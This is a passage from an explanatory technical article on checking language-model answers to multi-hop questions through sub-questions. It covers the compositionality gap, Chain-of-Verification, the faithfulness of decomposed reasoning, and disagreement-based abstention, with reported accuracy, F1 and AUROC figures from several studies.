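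They also report that the decision to rely on memory was correct 96.9% of the time on TriviaQA and 97.8% on Bamboogle. These figures rest partly on the assumption that if the final answer was right, every remembered sub-answer behind it was too, which the researchers didn't check. When the final answer was wrong, they counted a remembered sub-answer as right only if two other language models both judged it right. Under this stricter rule, the figures were 79.4% for TriviaQA and 93.8% for Bamboogle.

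The stricter figures come from the harder cases, so they probably understate how often the remembered answers were right overall. But the published rates imply that about six in seven of the remembered answers on TriviaQA counted as right automatically, because they came from questions with a correct final answer. The two checking models marked about one in five of the rest as wrong, although those answers had passed both tests.

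## If every sub-answer is right, is the whole answer right?

A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. For example, a small model may answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, even though it correctly answers that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. Models also sometimes answer a whole question correctly but get one of its sub-questions wrong. So even a system that could tell for certain which sub-answers were right would still have to work out what they imply about the whole answer.

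### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues, who also devised self-ask, introduced the compositionality gap to measure failures like the Hamlet one. The gap is the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong when asked the whole question, counting only those for which it answers every sub-question correctly. They found that the GPT-3 models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately.

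The Hamlet example comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 sub-questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 whole questions, a gap of 40%. With different wording, it got 14 right, reducing the gap to 30%. The models' typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures the gap in larger models on four tasks with 100 examples each. In two of the tasks, the model must recall facts to name the capital of the country a park is in or the birth year of a book's author. The other two are translating a word's opposite into Spanish and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

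| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, did better than ordinary models of the same generation. The improvement was much larger for OpenAI's pair than for DeepSeek's. Khandelwal and Pavlick could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how its models work.

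These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The models had to infer the task from ten pairs of inputs and outputs, with no written question, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models may well have smaller gaps. But written reasoning does not eliminate the problem. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced partly correct chains of reasoning even when they used the right number of hops.

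### Why a model fails to combine two facts it knows

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), experiments with models trained on artificial facts suggest that the earlier layers find the intermediate answer and the later layers use it to look up the final one. The second step seems to be the weak point. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies in which the model had found the correct intermediate answer but its later layers often did not use it.

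Asking the sub-questions separately avoids this weak point. Once a program has inserted "Denmark" to form "What is the capital of Denmark?", the name is part of the text, so the model can process it from the first layer and has to look up only one fact.

Whether a model can combine facts it knows also depends on its training data. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained models on facts about 100,000 individuals, such as their birthdays and friends. The models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday. Yet in most of the experiments, they could rarely answer "What is the birthday of X's friend?" if X had never appeared in such a combined fact during training. An unusual combination of well-known facts may therefore be harder for a model than its answers about each fact suggest.

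A model can also combine facts incorrectly when documents supply them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-hop science questions, found that an average of 58.6% of the wrong answers came after the system had retrieved evidence for every hop. A check for missing evidence would therefore have let more than half of the errors through.

### Right answers with wrong parts

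The opposite case, in which the whole answer is right but a sub-answer is wrong, has been studied for longer. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three systems that answered from paragraphs supplied with each question. One question was what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film this was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It had probably found the year by looking for a date near the band's name, without identifying the film.

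Of the whole questions that the systems answered correctly, between 49.8% and 60.4% had at least one sub-question that the same system got wrong. These figures count only exact matches with the reference answer as correct. If near matches such as "City of Angels" for "City of Angels (film)" also count, the range is 38% to 49% in Tang and colleagues' data.

The same data show how well sub-answers predict whole answers. The table uses the more lenient matching.

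| System | All whole answers that were wrong | Wrong when both sub-answers were right | Wrong when a sub-answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 29% | 10% | 42% |
| DecompRC | 23% | 8% | 39% |
| CogQA | 33% | 10% | 52% |

The whole answer was four to five times as likely to be wrong when a sub-answer was wrong. But if a system withheld every DecompRC answer that had a wrong sub-answer, about 61% of the withheld answers would be right. The system would catch 83% of the errors but answer only 51% of the questions. These figures assume that it can tell which sub-answers are wrong, which Tang and colleagues could do only because they had the correct answers. The three systems tested are far weaker than current language models, so the exact rates are of historical interest.

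Researchers call the trick in the Guns N' Roses example a reasoning shortcut, and such shortcuts were common in the datasets of the time. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reported a score of 67 out of 100 for a model that used only one paragraph to answer questions meant to require two.

A closed-book model has no paragraphs to search, but it can take a shortcut through names that often occur together. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, but the model could answer "the United States" just because text about Johansson often mentions it. The same guess would fail for Emma Stone, another American actress, who was born in 1988, the year of the Seoul Games.

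To rule out such guesses, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, which could not have occurred together in earlier training text. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one. So some right answers to two-hop questions come from combining facts, but a model's score on ordinary questions is likely to also include answers reached by shortcuts.

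A model may also have learned a direct link between the start and the end of a chain. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model as it answered. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they clearly saw the English opposite first. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they almost never detected the director's name. The name may have been present in a form that their method missed. But if the model goes straight from film to year, asking it who directed the film tests knowledge that it did not need for its answer.

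Mismatches in both directions seem to become less common as models improve. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) split 91 difficult science questions into 1,480 simpler ones and scored the answers at each level. They measured mismatch on a scale where 0 means none. The score for doing worse on the harder question than on the simpler ones fell from 0.176 for Llama 2 7B to 0.053 for Llama 3 70B, and the score for doing worse on the simpler ones fell from 0.134 to 0.044. Unlike the two-hop tests, these questions ask for explanations rather than single facts.

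### Checking a draft with separate questions

A sub-question can be easier to answer alone than as part of a longer task. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this idea. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
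4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list did not include her.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, a model from 2023. When it was asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names it gave were right. When it was asked a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were right. Part of the difference may be because a text about a politician usually gives a birthplace, but few texts about a city list every politician born there.

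Checking more than doubled the share of correct names in the final lists, from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the correct names, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as relatively small. If the revision added no new names, about 92% of the names it removed were wrong. If it had removed names at random, about 83% would have been wrong, because that was the share of wrong names in the draft.

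Results were better for short biographies. An automatic fact-checker rated 55.9% of statements correct before checking and 71.4% after, while the average number of statements per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. On average, checking removed roughly half of the wrong statements in each biography and reduced the number of correct ones by about 0.5.

Checking worked better when the model answered the checking questions without seeing its draft. On a harder set of list questions, 12% of the names in the drafts were right. This rose to 15% when the model wrote and answered the checking questions in a single call, and to 22% when it answered each in a separate call. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat mistakes it can already see. For the biographies, having the model explicitly compare each answer with the draft raised the share of correct statements from 63.7% to 71.4%.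 A model can evidently answer a sub-question correctly and still fail to notice that the answer contradicts its draft.

Open questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" are also better checks than yes-or-no questions such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", because models tend to agree with a suggested fact whether or not it is right. On the harder lists, with each question asked in a separate call, 22% of the names were right using open questions and 19% using yes-or-no questions.

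### Does the final answer depend on the sub-answers?

Correct sub-answers are only weak evidence that the final answer is right if the model didn't use them to reach it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. The answer can be right or wrong whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with answering sub-questions in one call and in separate calls. With separate calls, as in Madhwal and colleagues' step-by-step run, the model did not see the original question until the final call. They tested a model from the time of Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

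Nobody can directly observe how a model arrives at its answer, so researchers have measured the faithfulness of its reasoning through its behaviour. In one test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step of its reasoning and continue, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it did, the answer depended at least partly on that step. In another, the user added a remark suggesting a wrong option. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy showed that the written steps left out something that had influenced the answer.

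| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering each sub-question in a separate call protected the model best from the user's suggestion, because the sub-questions usually did not repeat it. Answering them all in one call gave no such protection and did worse than ordinary reasoning. Separate calls also did better in a third test, in which the researchers cut the reasoning short, because the model needed more of its sub-answers before it settled on its final answer. But when all the sample questions in the prompt had "A" as the correct option, the three methods resisted the pattern about equally.

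Even with separate calls, about two-thirds of the inserted mistakes left the final answer unchanged. The model did not necessarily ignore those sub-answers. Many decompositions included introductory questions or ruled out options one by one, so a mistake in one step may not have mattered. Half of the questions also had only two options, and a model that reasons from a false step can still choose the right one.

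Separate calls lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with ordinary reasoning. Madhwal and colleagues found a similar loss in 2026 with much newer models. In the earlier study, the loss occurred partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. This fault may now be less common. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 statements that a language model had extracted from longer answers, and only 13 (3.2%) needed more context to make sense. But extracting statements from a finished text is probably easier than planning sub-questions before there is an answer.

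### Checking an answer against each criterion

*Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions* (Balepur, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes answer-based claim decomposition, a method that turns a question with several criteria into a list of claims with a blank for the answer. One question was which American actress, born on 4 December 1964, appears in the film *Chaplin*. GPT-3.5 answered "Robert Downey Jr." The system put his name into each claim and asked the model whether the claim was true.

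The model accepted that Downey stars in *Chaplin*, which is true, and that he was born on 4 December 1964, which is false. It rejected the claim that he is an American actress, and that one rejection was enough to show that the answer was wrong. When asked the open question "When was Robert Downey Jr. born?", the model gave the correct date in April 1965. So it had the information to reject the false birthday too, but did not use it when the question was true-or-false.

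The table shows the average share of claims that GPT-3.5 labeled true. It leaves out the claim about what type of thing the answer is, such as "a person", because the model nearly always labeled it true.

| Question set | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 89% | 58% |
| HotpotQA, easy | 77% | 55% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 77% | 48% |
| ObscureQA (expert trivia) | 61% | 49% |

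Right answers met more of the criteria than wrong ones in every set, but the difference was smallest for the expert trivia, where the check would be most useful because GPT-3.5 got 70% of the answers wrong. Right answers also failed on many claims, so withholding an answer after any failure would block many right ones.

Some of these false alarms came from the wording of the claims. One claim was that Vienna "has" a bishop named Melchior Klesl. The model rejected it because someone else holds the office now, although Klesl held it centuries ago. Another was that the United Arab Emirates "has one tower named Burj Al Arab", which the model rejected because the country has many towers. Newer models may write more careful claims, but this kind of check will always depend on the exact wording.

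### What follows from a pass or a failure

A failed sub-question is a good reason to investigate an answer, but it is not proof that the answer is wrong. An answer that really breaks one of the criteria is wrong, and no direct answer can be right if a presupposition really is false. But the system relies on the model's judgment that a criterion or presupposition fails, and the bishop of Vienna example shows how that can mislead. A mistaken hop is weaker evidence, because the final answer can still be right. For the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died, a model might think that he died in Derry instead of Belfast and still correctly answer "the pound sterling".

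Passing every sub-question supports the answer assembled from the sub-answers more than it supports the model's direct answer. The assembled answer must be right if the decomposition is complete, the sub-answers are right and the model combines them correctly. But the model may not have used any of those facts for its direct answer, as the compositionality gap shows. In practice, a pass usually means only that the model gave a sub-answer and seemed confident about it, so the sub-answer could still be wrong.

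Errors are hardest to catch when the whole answer and the sub-answers share them. Suppose the model's training data included a web page that named the wrong man as Tobermory's first postmaster. Asked directly where the first postmaster was born, the model gives that man's birthplace. Asked first who the postmaster was and then where he was born, it gives the same man's name and the same birthplace. Every sub-answer passes and the two final answers agree, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Further questions about the man's life wouldn't reveal it either, because the answers would also agree.

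Balepur and colleagues found signs of such shared errors. For 86 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, they put the correct answer through the same checks as the model's own. The correct answer met a larger share of the criteria in 14 cases, the same share in 56 and a smaller share in 16. Some ties are expected, since each question had only a few claims to check. Still, in about five cases out of six, the model's judgements gave no reason to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one. The system would need evidence from another source, such as the local archive, to find the right postmaster.

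## Does disagreement between the direct answer and the assembled answer reveal an error?

If a model answers a question directly and then through sub-questions, a mistake common to both routes produces matching answers, but many mistakes affect only one route. *Operadic consistency* (2026) gives the example "Who is the female star in Gone with the Wind married to?" The model's direct answer was Clark Gable, who was only her co-star. Through sub-questions, it named Vivien Leigh and then her two husbands, Herbert Leigh Holman and Laurence Olivier. A program can detect that something is wrong by comparing the two answers, without any information about Leigh's marriages.

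### The rule

The check has four steps:

1. The model answers the question directly.
2. The model answers the sub-questions, which lead to an assembled answer.
3. A second model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.
4. If they do, the system gives the direct answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

Madhwal and colleagues use the term "disagreement-based abstention" for declining to answer when the direct and assembled answers conflict. If a question has only one right answer, a real conflict shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. Abstaining prevents a confident error if the direct answer is wrong, but it withholds a right answer if only the assembled answer is wrong.

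*Operadic consistency* also has an example of this second case: "What mythology is the city where Eutychides was born in a part of?" When asked directly, the model correctly answered "Greek mythology." When asked the sub-questions, it correctly named the city, Sicyon, but then answered the second sub-question with Corinthia, the region where Sicyon lies. Unlike the original question, the second sub-question could be read as asking about geography.

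The third step also involves choices. Madhwal and colleagues' study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the two answers agreed. The judge was told to ignore differences in spelling and abbreviation and to accept numbers within 5% of each other, so population estimates of 1 million and 1.04 million would have counted as agreement. Dates had to match exactly. For the opening of the first Starbucks, GPT-5.1's direct answer was 31 March 1971 and its assembled answer was 30 March, the correct date, so the judge counted them as disagreeing.

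### A forerunner for questions about images

Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, used this comparison for questions about images. A model that can process images wrote the sub-questions, and the model under test answered them. The model under test and a language model that could not see the image then separately assembled an answer from the sub-answers. In one version, if the two assembled answers led to different verdicts on the direct answer, the system asked a second round of sub-questions.

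The second model was included because a model may keep its first answer regardless of the sub-answers. In one example, the model under test correctly recognised the birds in a picture as geese, but its assembled answer repeated the mistake in its direct answer. The text-only model reached a different answer from the same sub-answers, which revealed the error.

Yang and colleagues tested three models on six sets of questions. One of their measures is equivalent to Artificial Analysis's net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The table shows the averages out of 100. The older methods used the probability of the answer's words, the model's stated confidence (as a number or in words), or agreement between answers to four paraphrases of the question. The scores for always answering follow from each model's accuracy.

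| Model | Accuracy | Always answering | Best older method | Best version of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.9% | −0.2 | 18.2 | 21.2 |
| Idefics2 8B | 59.8% | 19.6 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 67.9% | 35.8 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

The advantage over always answering was smaller for the more accurate models. It almost disappeared for InternVL on the A-OKVQA dataset, where the model was right 88.5% of the time. Always answering would have scored 77.0, while the best version of the comparison scored 77.2 and the other four versions scored less than 77.0.

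A different version of the comparison worked best for each of the three models, and none of the five versions beat the best older method for all three. The comparison worked better for the weakest image model when the text-only model assembled the answers, but better for the strongest when it assembled its own. A designer would therefore have to test several versions before choosing one.

### Does splitting the question still improve the answers?

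Madhwal and colleagues applied the comparison to closed-book text questions in a conference paper published in July 2026. They tested nine models on 1,433 multi-hop questions from six existing datasets, and compared the direct answers with those from the one-call and step-by-step runs.

The table gives average accuracy by model size, with each model and each question set counting equally.

| Models | Direct answer | Change in one call | Change step by step |
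|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 20% | +10 points | +9 points |
| One with 32 billion | 24% | +12 points | +9 points |
| Two with 70 to 72 billion | 36% | +11 points | +12 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 | 69% | −1 point | −3 points |

The open models gained most on Bamboogle, where Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 31.7% when answering directly to 61.0% when answering step by step. They gained little on HotpotQA, and two of the six lost accuracy there in at least one of the two runs. The sub-questions may not account for all the gains in the one-call run, because that prompt included a few worked examples and the direct prompt had none.

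The three commercial models gained almost nothing from assembled answers, so replacing their direct answers would be pointless. Comparing the two answers could still be useful if a model tends to be wrong when they differ.

### Comparison with two cheaper checks

Madhwal and colleagues compared the rule with two simpler ways of getting a model to express doubt. One is to show the model its answer, ask "Are you sure?" and withhold the answer if it says no. The other is to tell the model beforehand that it may say "I don't know" and give it 15 sample questions with replies. The sample reply was an answer for the 11 questions the model had previously got right, and "I don't know" for the four it had got wrong.

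Their main measure was F1, which combines the precision and recall of abstention into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. The table gives F1 followed by AUROC for GPT-5.1. The fourth column is for comparing the direct answer with the one-call answer, and the last is for withholding an answer if either this comparison or asking "Are you sure?" casts doubt on it.

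| Question set | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" allowed | Comparison | Comparison plus "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (123 questions) | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.79 |
| CRAG (163) | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
| FRAMES (293) | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| HotpotQA (274) | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.81 |
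| Mintaka (298) | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.70 |
| MuSiQue (282) | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

The comparison clearly did better than both simpler checks on Bamboogle, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The Bamboogle result depends on only 19 wrong answers, of which the comparison caught 12 and "Are you sure?" caught 7. On CRAG, "Are you sure?" had a higher F1 than the comparison for all three commercial models.

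The paper gives detailed results for GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B. Across these three models and the six question sets, comparing the direct answer with the assembled answer gave a higher F1 than asking "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 cases, and a higher AUROC in 16. Comparing the direct answer with the step-by-step answer gave similar results. For GPT-5.1, it worked better on FRAMES (AUROC 0.77) but worse on Bamboogle (0.72).

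### What the user gains and loses

GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when asked directly. The comparison had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.59, which gives roughly these numbers per 100 questions:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System gives the answer | 45 | 19 | 64 |
| System abstains | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Without the check, 46% of the answers are wrong. With it, about 30% of the answers that reach the user are still wrong (19 of 64). The check also leaves about 36% of the questions unanswered and withholds about one in six right answers. The net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rises from 8 to 26, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

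Asking "Are you sure?" withholds far fewer answers than the comparison does. Its F1 and AUROC on the same questions imply that it withheld about a quarter of the wrong answers and about 2% of the right ones, so about 40% of the remaining answers would be wrong. Withholding more answers at random until only 64 per 100 remained would leave that percentage unchanged, so the comparison's 30% error rate is a real improvement and not just the result of withholding more answers.

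Mintaka is much easier, and GPT-5.1 got 86.2% of its questions right. The comparison had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.32. Of every 100 answers, the system would withhold between six and seven, about four of them wrong. This would lower the error rate among the answers given from about 14% to 10%. The system would withhold only one right answer in 40, but it would miss about two-thirds of the errors. The net score would rise by only about two points, from 72 to 75 after rounding.

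### Which of two conflicting answers is right?

When GPT-5.1's direct and assembled answers conflicted on MuSiQue, choosing one of them instead of abstaining would not have helped. Its direct and one-call answers were almost equally accurate (53.9% and 54.3%), so they must have been right about equally often when they conflicted. The figures above imply that the direct answer was right in about a quarter of the conflicts, the assembled answer in another quarter, and neither in the remaining half.

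Madhwal and colleagues give a higher figure. In their breakdown of disagreements, both answers were wrong in about 67% of cases, for GPT-5.1 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this breakdown seems to include more than disagreements. Its percentages for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka (17.0, 14.9 and 68.1) require at least 47 cases, but the model's direct and one-call answers differed on only about 19 of the 298 questions. The extra cases are probably questions on which the two answers were the same and wrong, an error the rule cannot detect.

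Some of the printed disagreements reveal an unclear question. One question asks for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's direct answer was the Wilshire Grand Center, which matched the reference, and its assembled answer was Salesforce Tower. The Wilshire Grand Center is taller if its spire counts, but Salesforce Tower has the higher roof. Another question asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. That city is Lahore in the Pakistani province of Punjab and Ludhiana in the Indian state of the same name. GPT-5.1's direct answer was 159 square kilometres, its assembled answer was 1,772, and the reference answer was 310. The assembled answer was about Lahore, and the reference may well have been about Ludhiana. In cases like these, asking the user what they meant would be more useful than answering "I don't know".

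### Why F1 and the "reliability multiplier" mislead

F1 can be high even if a check cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that always abstains has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the model's error rate. Qwen3-8B got 88.3% of the MuSiQue questions wrong, so always abstaining would give it an F1 of 0.94, while the comparison scored 0.91. For this model, always abstaining would match or beat the comparison on five of the six question sets, allowing for rounding. Even for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, always abstaining would score 0.63, close to the comparison's 0.66 and well above the 0.38 for asking "Are you sure?"

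AUROC is more informative because always abstaining scores only 0.5. Qwen3-8B's AUROC on MuSiQue was 0.65, so comparing the direct and assembled answers helps somewhat to detect errors, but the system still performs poorly. It withholds about 87 of every 100 answers, including about 60% of the correct ones, and about eight of the roughly 13 answers it gives are wrong.

Madhwal and colleagues also introduce a "reliability multiplier". Among the questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, it is the number where the assembled answer agreed divided by the number where it did not. The multiplier for GPT-5.1 is 42 on Mintaka and 5.3 on MuSiQue. For the smallest models, it is often close to 1 or below. They conclude that agreement is a stronger sign of accuracy in larger models.

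The multiplier doesn't support this conclusion, because it leaves out wrong answers and rises whenever the two answers agree more often, for whatever reason. If agreement had nothing to do with being right, GPT-5.1's multiplier would be about 15 (93.6 ÷ 6.4) on Mintaka, where its answers agreed on 93.6% of questions, and about 1.8 on MuSiQue, where they agreed on 64.9%. The actual multipliers, 42 and 5.3, are both about 2.9 times these chance values, so the eightfold difference between them comes from the higher overall agreement on Mintaka. Qwen3-8B's multiplier on MuSiQue is only 0.6, but that is about four times its chance value of 0.15.

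AUROC does not improve steadily with model size either. Averaged over the six question sets, it was 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.73 for GPT-5.1.

The study also reports correlations of up to 0.98 between accuracy and agreement across models and question sets, meaning that models with more right answers also agree with themselves more. An earlier study, *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023), found a similar relationship for GPT-3 and GPT-4 models on arithmetic. Some correlation is expected, because two right answers to a question normally agree, while two wrong ones can differ in many ways. These correlations don't measure how well disagreement picks out a single model's wrong answers.

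### Is a second route better than asking again?

Self-consistency also compares answers, but they all come from repeating the same direct question. Madhwal and colleagues first tested a version that collected seven answers and abstained if none appeared at least four times. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, this caught only 5% of the errors, while the comparison with the one-call answer caught 59%.

Requiring four matching answers out of seven is lenient, because a model can repeat a guess that often by luck. In a second test of every possible threshold, the best was always six or seven matching answers. The table gives the average AUROC on Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

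| Model | Asking seven times | Direct answer against one-call answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The comparison did much better than asking seven times for Llama and slightly better for the two Qwen models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only commercial model in this test, asking seven times had a higher AUROC and a higher F1 (0.67 against 0.61). Asking seven times has an advantage on AUROC because a count from one to seven can express several degrees of doubt, while the comparison gives only a yes or a no.

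Small differences like these may not carry over to other questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared several confidence signals, including agreement and the model's estimate of whether its answer was true, on 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult test. With so few questions, the margins of error were wide and no signal was clearly the best.

The strongest arguments for a second route are therefore the result for Llama and the fact that the comparison needs no tuning. Self-consistency needs a cutoff, and the designer has to collect questions with known answers to find a good one. The evidence doesn't show that a second route is better than self-consistency for the strongest models.

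### The test conditions were favourable

The main experiments used decompositions that Gemini 2.5 Flash generated and the researchers checked by hand. About one in seven of Qwen2.5-72B's unchecked decompositions was faulty. If every faulty decomposition led to a disagreement, and faults were equally common for questions the model gets right and wrong, GPT-5.1 would answer about 55% of the MuSiQue questions instead of 64%, and withhold more than a quarter of its right answers instead of a sixth. The error rate among the answers given would remain at about 30%, because the extra abstentions would be unrelated to whether an answer was right.

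The researchers removed 55 of their initial 1,488 questions, mainly because they were ambiguous, flawed or dependent on the current date, or had a faulty decomposition. For CRAG, they kept only multi-hop questions whose answers change slowly or not at all. The results therefore measure how well the comparison detects gaps in knowledge, but provide very little evidence about ill-posed requests. If the question and its sub-questions share a false assumption, as in the example of Iceland leaving the European Union, the model may well give the same baseless reasons whether it answers directly or through the sub-questions.

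Finally, the instruction to answer even when unsure raises the number of wrong answers, and those a model would not otherwise have given may be the easiest to catch. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow the instruction in one case. When asked for the father of the father of Anwer Ali, it directly answered "the grandfather of Anwer Ali", but it answered "Unknown" to both sub-questions. The comparison counted this as a disagreement. A system that allowed "Unknown" as an answer could have stopped after the first sub-question.

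### Errors that both routes repeat

The comparison misses any error that both answers share. Madhwal and colleagues blame such errors for the commercial models' weak results on CRAG, where GPT-5.1's recall was only 0.40.

Better models may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 15 more times and looked for errors that appeared every time. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, these repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. A measure of how widely the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, but 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors, which is little or no better than guessing. Tan and colleagues did not use sub-questions, which might make some of the repeated errors less consistent.

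They also had the models judge whether their own answers were true. This detected repeated errors less well than other errors, but it was usually better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Self-judgment can evidently catch some errors that a model repeats, which is a reason to combine the comparison with "Are you sure?" For GPT-5.1 on CRAG, the combination raised the AUROC to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for "Are you sure?" alone and 0.67 for the comparison alone. The combination also beat the comparison alone on four of the other five sets, though mostly by small amounts.

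The combination did not help weaker models. For Qwen3-8B, it raised F1 but lowered AUROC on all six sets. The system abstained more often but became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell on five of the six sets.

Another remedy is to involve a second model, since different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. When they combined it with a probe of the first model, AUROC on repeated errors rose in every test, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. This method requires access to both models' internal activity. Having a second model answer the sub-questions would be simpler, but neither study tested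 it.

### What the check costs

The one-call check uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Asking "Are you sure?" uses 1.3 times as many, and asking the question seven times uses 6.5 times as many. Adding "Are you sure?" to the one-call check would bring its total to about 5.9 times.

A user's bill may rise by less than this, because most of the additional tokens are input, and providers usually charge less for input than for output. The one-call check produces only 2.5 times as much output as a direct answer, while asking seven times produces about four times as much.

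The user also has to wait longer. In Yang and colleagues' image tests, a direct answer took 0.16 to 0.22 seconds, while the full check took five to seven seconds, mostly to write the sub-questions. The researchers had not optimised most of the process for speed, so these times are probably longer than necessary. But the system cannot compare the answers until it has both, and in the step-by-step run it may need the answer to one sub-question before it can start the next.

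## When should the system answer, answer in part, or abstain?

Comparing a direct answer with an assembled answer gives a single yes or no. The other checks give a separate result for each sub-question. To turn these results into one decision, the system needs a way to combine them, a threshold for the combined result, and a useful response when only some parts pass.

### Four ways to combine the results

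The question "What is the capital of the country where the director of the 2019 film *Parasite* was born?" has four sub-questions: who directed the film (Bong Joon-ho), which city he was born in (Daegu), which country Daegu is in (South Korea), and what that country's capital is (Seoul). Suppose the system has a calibrated confidence of 0.9 in each sub-answer, meaning that sub-answers of each kind are right nine times in ten.

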